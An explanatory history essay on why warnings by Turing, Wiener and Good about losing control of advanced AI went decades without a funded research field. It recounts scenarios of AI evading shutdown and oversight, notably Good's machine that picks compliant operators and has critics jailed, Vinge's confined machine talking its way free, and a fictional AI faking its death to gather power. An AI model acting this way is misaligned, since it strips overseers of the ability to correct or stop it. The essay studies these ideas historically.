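# Why early expert warnings about advanced AI did not produce a research field for decades

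## What counts as a research field, and when did this one begin?

AI safety is the research field concerned with preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including the loss of human control over them. About 1,100 people worked in it full time in 2025, according to Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. As early as 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing said in public that thinking machines would probably outstrip people and take control. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a similar warning in 1960. In 1970 the statistician I. J. Good called for an association to study the danger, but nobody set one up. The first lasting organisation dates from 2000, and mainstream AI researchers mostly ignored the question until about 2015. It is strange that half a century passed before anyone was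 paid to work on the problem, since computer scientists knew well who Turing, Wiener and Good were.

### AI from 1956 to 2000

AI itself had no such trouble getting started. In the summer of 1956, a small group of mathematicians, psychologists and engineers held a workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The mathematician John McCarthy had coined the name "artificial intelligence" for the occasion. Snodin and Kinniment, in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, date the discipline to that meeting. The researchers, many of whom had never met in person before, agreed there on its main foundations and aims.

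In the 1960s, ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded much of the AI research, chiefly at a few American universities. A smaller British effort, centred on Edinburgh, was called machine intelligence. The programs of that period mostly manipulated symbols according to hand-written rules. They proved theorems and solved textbook algebra problems, and some of the researchers who wrote them promised much more within a decade or two.

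The optimism faded in the mid-1970s. The mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review for Britain's research council in 1973, ARPA became stricter about military usefulness, and AI entered the first of its "winters", periods in which funding and confidence fell sharply. Companies and governments began investing again around 1980 in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. These proved brittle and expensive to maintain, and a second winter began at the end of the decade. In the 1990s researchers turned to statistics and narrower problems, and many avoided the term AI. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. Most of the discipline adopted neural networks only after 2012. These networks learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, and they underlie present systems. So throughout this period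 nobody could study an example of advanced AI, meaning machines that match or exceed people across most intellectual work.

### The marks of a field

A research field is a group of people who earn their living working on a shared set of problems, and who have regular meetings, places to publish, funding and new entrants. A few worried people publishing warnings do not make a field, and neither does a single grant or conference. Each feature of a field leaves evidence that can be dated. The most important here is dedicated funding, which is money that someone gives repeatedly and expressly for the study of a danger.

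Bioethics, which took shape just as Good was making his appeal, shows the traces a field leaves when it grows successfully. Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) recounts how Willard Gaylin and Daniel Callahan founded the Hastings Center in 1969, with the Rockefeller Foundation among its first funders. The centre hired staff, ran workshops and started what soon became the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute in 1971, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. None of the 94 American medical schools that replied to a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84 per cent did by 1984. Muehlhauser concludes that funders of young fields have tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and centres, and that these often work.

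### 2000 or 2015?

In AI safety, these signs of a research field appeared about fifteen years apart, which is largely why people disagree about when the field began.

Those who date the field to 2000 count from its first paid staff. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, traces the field to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that year. Even this date is a little early, since Yudkowsky first meant the institute to speed up the development of advanced AI and turned to the danger later. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, also place the start of the community in the early 2000s, though they still call the field "emerging" two decades later.

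Those who date the field to the mid-2010s point to its research centre, technical agenda and publication venues. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a centre for the subject at Berkeley. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, also from 2016, with turning a philosophical concern into a technical agenda. It listed five problems that a newcomer with a machine learning degree could start working on, among them reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers also gained places to publish, and Roytburg and Miller count 2,874 papers purely on safety at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, write that researchers "substantially formalized" the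 field from the mid-2010s.

In the mid-2010s, people close to the field thought it had barely begun. Notes published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2015) from a conversation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom describe a field "in its early days", and Muehlhauser, who worked there, still considered it nascent in mid-2016. Later estimates of staff numbers also suggest a small field, though they are uncertain. McAleese's model in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gave about 50 full-time staff for 2015. A reader who had been around then guessed 30 at most, counting only research on existential risk, and McAleese conceded that 50 was too high because the model assumes each organisation has had its present number of staff since it opened.

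Both dates are right, but for different milestones. Snodin reports on ten fields that set out to build a technology. Eight became self-sustaining, which means they could attract money and expertise without relying on one small group of people or funders. The median time from the first deliberate exploration of the technology to that point was 18 years, though genetic circuits took 5 and cultured meat took 63. AI safety's growth looks ordinary if it is measured from 2000 to the later 2010s, but it was slower than all eight if the start date is 1951.

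The comparison is rough, because Snodin and Kinniment are not historians of these subjects and usually spent ten to twenty hours on each, and because a field that studies a danger may not grow like one that builds a product. By their strict definition, AI safety might not qualify even today, since outside the AI companies it still depends heavily on what Transformer calls a tight circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money does the most good. Still, by this comparison, the work spread at about the usual speed once somebody was paying for it, so the fifty years before that are the part that needs explaining.

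### Was the work really missing?

One could argue that people did AI safety research all along under other names. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group was about noise and outliers, i.e. whether a system still works when its inputs are messy. Many others were about monitoring, or about inputs an attacker has designed to fool the system. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh regard all this as a continuation of the engineering that keeps aircraft and nuclear plants from failing. Bo and colleagues likewise trace the roots of AI safety to safety engineering and the ethics of technology.

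How far the objection applies depends on what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine a very simple definition, under which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. By that definition, an engineer in 1985 who checked a medical expert system for dangerous advice was doing AI safety, and there is no fifty-year gap. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the definition is in tension with the way many people in the field talk about it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, is a history of something much narrower, the prevention of risks comparable to human extinction.

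The case that AI safety research continues older safety engineering is weaker than it looks. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh chart publications only from 2015 and find growth only from 2016. Their review shows that recent papers resemble that older work, not that earlier engineers studied the problem Turing and Wiener raised. Reliability engineers ask whether a machine does what its designers specified, whereas Turing and Wiener had in mind a machine that works extremely well but that its owners can no longer correct or switch off. Making such a machine more reliable does not help and might make matters worse.

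Before 2000, some people cared whether computers were safe, but nobody seems to have had steady funding to study how people might lose control of advanced AI. Only the lack of funding for that narrower topic is puzzling.

### Frickel and Gross's theory

Sociologists have a theory about why some ideas acquire a field and others do not. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, study "collective efforts to pursue research programs or projects for thought" that meet resistance from other scholars. They treat these efforts as a kind of social movement. Scott Frickel put the underlying assumption bluntly in an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*: it is largely a mistake to think that the best new ideas drive science, because the ideas that win are those whose champions organise support for them. (Muehlhauser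 was running MIRI at the time, so the interest was practical.)

The theory has four conditions. One concerns whether a movement starts at all, and the rest concern whether it succeeds:

- A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people have a complaint about the way their discipline is going. Harold Garfinkel's quarrel with Talcott Parsons, the leading American sociologist of the day, produced ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday situations.
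- It is more likely to succeed when it has access to resources such as grants, jobs and prestige. Bioethics had the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations.
- It does better with more places where members can meet possible recruits, for instance laboratories, conferences and graduate departments. The Kennedy Institute had its 55 graduate students.
- Its members have to frame their ideas in a way that appeals to people already in the discipline. Advocates of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, did the reverse. They courted the public before they had done much science and disparaged the cryobiologists next door, and Muehlhauser thinks the resulting hostility plausibly stunted their field.

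Framing is the way someone describes a danger, and it determines who sees that danger as their concern. *New academic fields as social movements* (2005), a management studies paper with AI among its worked examples, makes the related point that newcomers must also adopt the norms and style of the established fields around them.

Turing, Wiener and Good clearly had high status. It is less clear that they had a complaint about the field, since one can expect machines to take over without thinking that AI researchers are doing their jobs badly. It is also unclear how much status matters, because a prestigious advocate did not seem to be necessary in the ten fields that Snodin describes. If so, resources, recruitment and framing explain more of the delay.

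The philosopher Daniel Little, in *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), objects to calling this a "theory". He would rather call it a set of generalisations about what helps or hinders a movement, which say little about how any of it works in a particular case. That seems fair, as the conditions are more useful as a checklist than as a law. They also don't separately include sudden events, which may matter a lot. Megan Kinniment's *Self-Sustaining Fields Literature Review* describes a study in which discoveries and outside triggers figured in about 60 per cent of emerging research topics, and the most common outside trigger was government action.

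### Comparing cases, and measuring the delay

Fields that never formed leave few records, so comparisons of fields cover mostly successes. Frickel and Gross included failed movements to guard against this. Snodin and Kinniment tried to do the same and found two, atomically precise manufacturing (building objects atom by atom) and a programme to reverse ageing. Mainstream scientists had pushed back against both, and neither had a prototype. But Snodin points out that the two researchers knew of these examples through futurist circles, where one would expect to hear of ambitious ideas that mainstream scientists dislike. Muehlhauser, Snodin and McAleese also all write from within or near the community that wanted AI safety to grow.

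Comparing AI with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) or climate change runs into the same problem, since both of those warnings led to funded research. Even if eminent scientists raised the alarm in both cases, that is weak evidence that their eminence mattered, because eminent scientists may have raised just as many alarms that everyone has since forgotten. The history of AI partly solves this problem. The same warning failed to produce a research field for fifty years and then succeeded, so one can compare the two periods.

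To compare AI with other cases, this report measures the delay as the number of years from the first public warning by a recognised expert to the first dedicated funding. Using funding as the endpoint, rather than a mature field, avoids the dispute over whether the AI field began in 2000 or 2015. A long delay is not necessarily a failure, because ten years matters much more when a dangerous experiment is already under way than when nobody knows how to build the dangerous machine. For AI, the delay runs from 1951 to 2000, or to a few years later if one counts only money meant for safety.

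## What did the early experts warn of?

Turing expected thinking machines to overtake people, while Wiener feared a machine that pursues a badly stated purpose too fast for anyone to intervene. Good explained why machines might overtake people suddenly, though for most of his life he was more hopeful than afraid. He was the only one of the three who asked people to organise, but he did so where few computer scientists would see it.

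### Turing's radio talk

While working at Bletchley Park, Britain's code-breaking centre, during the Second World War, Turing was already talking to colleagues about machines that could think. His colleague Donald Michie, later a leader of machine intelligence research in Edinburgh, recalled that some of Turing's younger associates "were fired by this, although most regarded it as cranky". The computer scientist Brian Randell quoted this from a letter Michie sent him in *On Alan Turing and the Origins of Digital Computers* (1972).

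In about 1951, Turing gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He said that once machine thinking had started, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

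Turing argued little more than this. He gave no date and proposed no precautions. He referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel, in which a society has destroyed its machines for fear that they would become its masters.

Turing did not take the matter further. In 1952 a court convicted him of gross indecency over an affair with a man, and he died in 1954. There is no record of a student or collaborator who worked on the question with him. His closest successor was I. J. Good, his chief statistician for much of the war. The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, describes the two of them discussing intelligent machines at Bletchley, although he thinks those discussions led indirectly to Good's later ideas.

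### Wiener on speed and purpose

Wiener made a much more detailed case, which did not depend on machines becoming cleverer than people. He presented it in a December 1959 lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, whose journal, *Science*, printed a version in May 1960.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with a common reassurance, that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. People inferred from this that a machine must always remain open to correction. Wiener rejected the whole idea, and his evidence was an IBM program that played checkers. The program gave numerical weights to such things as the number of pieces and their mobility, and chose the move with the highest total. From time to time it stopped playing, went back over the record of past games, and looked for the weights that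 went best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat the man who had programmed it. (That man, Arthur Samuel, soon wrote to *Science* to disagree.)

Wiener granted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they built, but warned that their criticism might come long after it mattered. For example, people might need a year to work out what a machine is doing, while the machine finishes in an hour. He compared this to a driver who sees the wall too late to brake.

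The same point applies to switching the machine off. Wiener described patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they cannot feel where their limbs are. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch may not know that it is time to use it until it is too late. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner could be bankrupted by unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

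The rest of Wiener's argument is about purpose. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener thought machines would carry out instructions this literally, and he worried about nuclear war. A machine cannot learn when to launch missiles from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably leave nobody alive. Its designers would have to train it on war games. If the game's rules for winning differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may sacrifice national survival to win on points. So when people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they need to have given it the purpose they actually want, not what Wiener called "a colorful imitation of it".

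The danger Wiener described arises only when a machine has the wrong purpose and acts too fast for its owner to correct it. His warning is harder to dismiss than Turing's because it could apply to quite stupid machines. Wiener himself thought that the brain would remain better than machines at some level for a long time. He also saw a more general problem, which he compared to slavery. A master wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought that as machines became more capable, they would come closer to the dominance that Butler had imagined.

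He ends the article by asking scientists to use "the full strength of our imagination" to examine where their new powers might lead, and not to assume that faster is better. This is a private duty for each scientist. His audience in Chicago was the association's Committee on Science in the Promotion of Human Welfare, which was about as close as any of these warnings came to an existing organization that could take up the work, but in the article he does not ask the committee to do anything.

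Wiener had an audience. In his autobiography he wrote that after the war he decided to move from the greatest secrecy to the greatest publicity about the dangers of the new machines. A few years after his book *Cybernetics* came out in 1948, TIME's *Come the Revolution* called him a prophet to whom hard-headed businessmen listened. In February 1964 he gave U.S. News & World Report a long interview, published as *Machines Smarter Than Men?* Asked whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely that danger "if we don't take a realistic attitude". He repeated the point about war games, but mostly he blamed people for worshipping gadgets and being too lazy or cowardly to make their own decisions. He said that letting machines become smarter than people would be suicide, not assassination. Much of the interview was about jobs and Soviet progress in automation.

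The *Science* article describes the technical problem of stating a purpose correctly to a machine that acts too fast for people to correct it. The interview treats this largely as a matter of character, specifically laziness, which people would naturally remedy with more effort rather than laboratory research.

Wiener died the month after the interview appeared. His last book, *God and Golem, Inc.*, came out the same year and discussed learning machines as part of a study of the relations between science and religion. He had many followers in cybernetics, but there is no sign that any of them took up this problem as a research topic.

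### Good's intelligence explosion

Good came to the subject when IBM asked him to assess the Perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognise simple visual patterns. He decided that such networks were as likely as conventional programming to lead to an intelligent machine. (Barrat dates this to 1960, but Good's IBM lecture on perceptrons is dated 1959.) In that lecture, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that a good enough machine could be put to work designing a better one, and that "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. "The important thing", he added, would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

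He returned to the idea in 1962, in a chapter on the social implications of artificial intelligence. He expected intelligent machines to cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing efficient robots. He also expected them to give useful political and economic advice, which these problems would make necessary.

The version that people still quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It goes like this:

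1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
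5. People would never need to invent anything again, so long as the machine was "docile enough" to explain how they could stay in control of it.

The first three steps are hard to dispute because they follow mostly from the definition. The weak point is step 4. Suppose the first redesign brings some gain in ability and each later redesign brings half the gain of the one before. Then improvement goes on forever, but the total never exceeds twice the first gain, so there is no explosion. If each gain is at least as large as the last, the total has no ceiling. Good's premises don't determine which of these is true. The mathematician John von Neumann had described the same kind of threshold in 1949 lectures on machines that build other machines, which Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about the danger. Von Neumann said that below a certain complexity,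 each machine can only build simpler ones, while above it the process can become "explosive". Good did not show that intelligence works this way, or where the threshold would lie.

Good also had to explain why anyone would build the first such machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had joked that there was no point in making a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But if engineers could build one at all, he thought it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He considered it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the end of the twentieth century.

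Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat points out that people usually leave this sentence out, along with the proviso about docility. In his reading, Good thought that human intelligence could not cope with nuclear weapons, pollution and war, and that only better thinking could save people from them. If that is right, Good saw the machine as a way to save people and its danger as a complication. The paper's abstract starts with the line about survival, goes on to Good's theory of how the brain works, and does not mention losing control of the machine.

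Good's proviso, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, is circular, because people could trust its answer only if it were already under control. In 1959 he wanted the machine to aim to serve human beings, and by 1965 he wanted it to be docile, but he did not explain how to achieve either. A reader in 1965 who took him completely seriously could reasonably have concluded that people should build such a machine as soon as possible.

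### The 1970 appeal

Good moved to Virginia Tech as a professor of statistics in 1967, and while there he made his only attempt to get other people to organise. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) took up thirteen pages of the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. Two of the abstract's six sentences are about the ultraintelligent machine and what to do about it, which suggests that most of the paper was about other things. Good reviewed the history of computers and sorted them into thirteen generations, of which the last five had yet to arrive. The historian Paul Ceruzzi (2022) remembers that Good expected one of the later computers to say "Cogito ergo sum" of its own accord, and soon afterwards "I am that I am", God's words to Moses. Good also forecast many uses for computers and mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", based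 on computerised cooperation between countries.

The case for acting was a statistician's case. Good allowed that the chance of having the machine soon might be small, but he thought the consequences "so enormous, good or bad" that people should already be considering it. This is reasoning by expected value, where one multiplies how much an outcome matters by how likely it is. Someone who gave the machine a one per cent chance of arriving within twenty years, and who thought it would settle everyone's future, should consider a few people's time a very cheap precaution. (The figures are only an illustration.)

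The problem with such arguments is that there are many unlikely catastrophes, and people can't start an association for each. To single one out, a person needs a reason to take it more seriously than the rest, and the members need something useful to do. Good's reason was the explosion argument, but he had much less to say about what the members would do. The words "good or bad" also matter, because enormous stakes in both directions are a reason to think hard about the machine but not obviously a reason to delay it.

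Good's best warning was about the off switch. Some people had suggested that operators should be ready to cut the machine's power. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Good described how this might fail. The machine could recommend who its operators should be, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Each of the early steps would look like ordinary good advice. Good concluded that people should, if they can, watch the "motivation" of machines as carefully as they ought to watch that of politicians.

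This goes further than Wiener's warning. Wiener's operator wants to stop the machine but lacks the information to do so in time. In Good's story, the machine has arranged for its operators to have a comfortable job and no wish to stop it, so the faster warning lights that might help Wiener's operator would not help them.

Even so, the paper's tone was not alarmed throughout. If machines replaced people and turned out not to be conscious, Good wrote, there would be "only a zombie world", complex and interesting but with nobody there to be interested. He gave such a world a value of zero. He then said that many human societies, where most people had lived in misery and a few in luxury, had a value below zero, so a zombie world would be preferable. This position is consistent for someone who adds up happiness and suffering, but it is odd to find it so near an appeal for safeguards.

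Good's appeal is very short. He hoped that by 1980 "the implications and the safeguards will have been thoroughly discussed", gave this as his main reason for raising the matter, and wrote that "an association for considering it should be started", without saying by whom. The abstract and the passages quoted by later writers contain no founding member, sum of money, host institution or list of research questions. Barrat describes Good as a celebrity at Virginia Tech, with a higher salary than the university's president, but does not mention him writing to a foundation or calling a meeting. Good seems to have left the founding to his readers, whereas two people who wanted a centre for bioethics had founded the Hastings Center themselves only the year before his appeal.

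### Who read it?

The paper did find readers, but it was slightly famous for a while because of its list of computer generations rather than its warning. Good had included in the list a British code-breaking machine of 1943, with about 1,000 gas-filled tubes, and had named some of the people who worked on it. The machine was Colossus, which the government still considered secret. Michie had asked the Cabinet Office that same summer for permission to release some of the story, and the security authorities had refused.

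Randell cited Good's paper for this entry within two years, while trying to find out what Turing had done in the war. In *A Turing Enigma* (2012), he called it the most startling of several "rather obscure" references to the work at Bletchley. Ceruzzi, who came across the paper in a Kansas City library a year or two after it appeared, also remembers it as the first public discussion of Colossus, the wartime computer. When Randell circulated a draft that quoted the entry, Michie, one of the best-placed people in British machine intelligence, corrected a number in it. Good had given the machine's pulse rate as 100,000 per second, but the true figure was 5,000.

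In 2012, people discussing these risks on an online forum claimed that a paper due out that year would be the first to cite the 1970 paper for its discussion of superintelligence. This may well be true, though it is hard to prove that no earlier citation exists. The known early citations are all about Colossus, which fits the claim. The most likely exception is a 1974 article by Julius Lukasiewicz, who wrote that human survival may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. But that sentence closely follows the opening of Good's 1965 paper, so it is not evidence that Lukasiewicz had seen the 1970 one.

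The choice of journal probably explains some of this. Good's appeal appeared in a new environmental journal, which suited an article about the side effects of technology, but few programmers would have had reason to read it. It does not seem to have drawn even a rebuttal. Wiener's article appeared in *Science*, which went to researchers in every discipline, and a leading programmer published a reply within months.

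Obscurity explains at most part of the delay, because Good's general idea, though not his appeal, reached far more people than most scientists ever do. He advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and in December 1968 the novelist Arthur C. Clarke explained the ultraintelligent machine to the readers of *Playboy*. Clarke's article, *The Mind of the Machine*, quotes Good's remark that building one would be "playing with fire", which had once helped to keep the other animals at bay. Clarke replied that this time people might be the other animals. He also noted that "very few, if any" studies of the social impact of computers had addressed whether people could keep control. Wiener had considerable prestige and reached the readers of *Science* and *TIME*, but no research field came of that either.

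### Warnings from 1974 to 1998

Writers continued to raise the danger occasionally. Muehlhauser's timeline has eight entries from 1959 to 1993, about one every four years, and three of them are for Good. Two others are for novels, and one of those entries also covers an argument by a writer called Cade. In 1966 Cade described a dilemma for governments. A government that restricted what its advisory machine could know would get poor advice, one that did not would in effect surrender control, and any country that refused to use such machines would be dominated by those that did.

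Lukasiewicz wrote in 1974, as Good had, that an ultraintelligent machine might either rescue humanity or replace it. He doubted that a merely intelligent person could predict what such a machine would do, but he could not resist speculating.

In 1982 Good considered how to make such a machine ethical. He wrote that philosophers had worked on ethics for 2,500 years without coming near a solution, so one approach was to build the machine first and then ask it. This repeats his 1965 idea of a docile machine that advises people, and it has the same flaw. It is also hard to reconcile with his 1970 story, in which the trouble starts when people take the machine's advice.

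Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, returned to the subject in a 1984 afterword to *True Names*, a novella by the mathematician Vernor Vinge. Muehlhauser lists the afterword with works about machines that carry out their instructions with disastrous results, which was Wiener's theme. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" and that people should keep developing them anyway. He argued that a deadly virus or an asteroid would arrive sooner or later, and that a more capable culture would have a better chance of surviving it. Good had opened his 1965 paper with much the same thought.

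Vinge argued in 1993 that nobody could keep a superintelligent machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters whose thinking was a million times slower than their own. Over the years, he argued, such a prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to release. Wiener had already described the gap in speed, and Good had described a machine that escapes by giving advice. Vinge quoted Good's 1965 paper, so at least some of these writers knew the earlier work.

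Muehlhauser thinks the ideas developed gradually as they passed from person to person. He has a point, since his timeline contains several new ones. By 1977, for instance, it includes the idea that a machine might fake its own death and gather power in secret, though this comes from a novel, *The Adolescence of P-1*. But in a working field, someone would have tried to find out whether Good's threshold exists, or designed an operator's job that the machine could not corrupt, and the next person would have started from the result. Each of these writers more or less started from the beginning. Muehlhauser's timeline has no entry for Wiener's article. When a reader asked whether compiling it had been worth the effort, he said there had always been a remote chance that the old literature held a good idea he had not met elsewhere, but he had not found one. By 2012, later writers had either thought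 of the good ideas he found there again or picked them up at second hand.

None of the later authors seems to have had students or paid colleagues working on the question, and Good had none either. He continued to work on statistics at Virginia Tech. In 1998, when he was 82, he wrote a short third-person biography of himself for the ceremony at which the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. In it he recalled the first sentence of the 1965 paper and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from preventing the machines from taking over, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings." Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. According to Barrat, probably only Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton, knew that it existed, and she gave Barrat a copy after Good's death.

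## How did computer scientists reply?

Wiener's main evidence was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, and Samuel wrote the best-known reply. *Science* printed it in September 1960, four months after Wiener's article. In the passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it "does not possess a will", and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

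### Does a dangerous machine need a will?

The danger Wiener described did not depend on the machine having a will. If the machine in his bottle factory bought more glass and ran a night shift to maximise production, those would be subsidiary intentions in Samuel's sense, and the owner would still go bankrupt. Samuel's account helps explain how this happens, because a mistake in the main purpose carries over into the subsidiary intentions derived from it. Wiener told stories about genies because they carry out wishes literally, as computers do.

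Samuel and Wiener's underlying disagreement was about what it means to put something into a machine. Samuel had restated, almost word for word, the claim that Wiener began his article by rejecting. The claim could mean either that every move follows from instructions somebody wrote or that somebody foresaw and wanted every move. Samuel was right in the first sense, but only the second would be reassuring. His own program, which beat him, is a counterexample to the second, because he wrote the rule by which it adjusted its weights but did not choose the weights it ended up with.

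*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports Samuel's explanation of that defeat to *Fortune* magazine. He said the machine won only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis "that would take man years to make". He meant that there was nothing superhuman about the win. But Wiener was worried about machines that could do years of human analysis in seconds.

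Samuel made a better argument when he told Burck that people seem to need more understanding to make a machine intelligent than the machine will have. He expected programs that would change their own rules, and even programs that would tell a machine how to design "a second and more powerful machine". Good based his intelligence explosion on the same prospect a year later, but Samuel concluded that people would "necessarily be on top", because nobody could write such a program without first working out how to design machines. If capability and control both come from understanding, they grow together and there is little danger to study. That was a fair inference from most programs of 1964, which people wrote line by line. It is much weaker for a machine that learns, since its designer can understand the learning rule without understanding what the machine has learned.

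Samuel allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain that could act independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added other people's estimate that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost over $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. That estimate does not match Burck's own figures of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which give a cost of about $10.5 billion, less than the United States spent on the Apollo programme. Samuel had a sounder reason for doubting that such a machine could be built, which was that nobody knew how the brain was wired.

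Samuel did not become more worried later. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commented on a paper that Wiener had written in 1952, before Wiener became so alarmed. He criticised the early Wiener for underestimating computers and the later one for "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". Samuel thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified".

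In 1960 Samuel had argued from what machines cannot do, but in 1981 he argued from what computers had done since, which was mostly good. This is reasonable evidence against Wiener's more immediate fears, which did not require clever machines, but weak evidence about machines far more capable than any that existed in 1981. In the same comments, Samuel quoted a line from Wiener's 1952 paper, that the dangers of the machine "are not those of an independent will" but come from "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel used the line only as a sign of Wiener's early complacency, but it shows that Wiener had ruled out machines having a will of their own eight years before Samuel's refutation.

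### "Only what it is programmed to do"

The idea that a computer does only what someone has programmed it to do is older than computers. Ada Lovelace wrote something close to it in 1843 about Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine, and Turing tried to answer her in 1950. Some computer builders believed it. Howard Aiken of Harvard, who had built some of the first large computers, was infuriated when people called them mechanical brains. He said in The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) that the machines "can't think any more than a stone".

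The idea was also good for business. *Collier's* had published "Can a Mechanical Brain Replace You?", and *Fortune* had predicted that office robots would "eliminate the human element". Ensmenger (2010), a historian of computing, describes how IBM worked from the early 1950s to reassure the public that computers were not about to take over. IBM helped with the film *Desk Set*, a comedy in which the staff of a reference library wrongly fear that a computer will replace them. An article from Penn State describes a full-scale public relations campaign by the business-machine industry that included testimony before Congress. In Time's *The Brain Builders*, IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., promised to automate "slow and laborious human drudgery", leaving people free for creative thought.

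In *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*, Paul Armer wrote at the time that computer builders had been quick to deny that their machines could think. Armer worked on computing at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, and he wanted to improve the climate for AI research. Such denials made it harder to argue that the research was worth doing, but an open discussion of how intelligent machines might get out of hand would not have helped him either. The manufacturers wanted to keep their customers calm and Armer wanted the public to be friendlier to AI, so neither had much reason to take up Wiener's question.

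Samuel worked for IBM and wrote one of its game-playing programs. According to a history from NCCU, a university in Taiwan, publicity for these programs upset IBM's shareholders and clients. Samuel would therefore have gained little at IBM by agreeing with Wiener. This doesn't make his argument wrong, and he still rejected Wiener's fears in 1981.

By 1962 Good thought the saying was becoming less convincing. Samuel's program could already beat Samuel himself, and in 1956 a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw had proved a theorem more briefly than Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* did, using a proof that nobody had put into the machine in any ordinary sense.

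If the saying ruled out surprise and disobedience in computers, it would also rule them out in people. Newell and Simon told Burck that people are no less determinate than computers, since their genes program them at birth and experience programs them after that. By that standard, nothing comes out of a person that has not been put in, yet people surprise and disobey each other all the time. Samuel had said that his opponents must believe either in magic or that the will is an illusion, and Newell and Simon more or less accepted the second.

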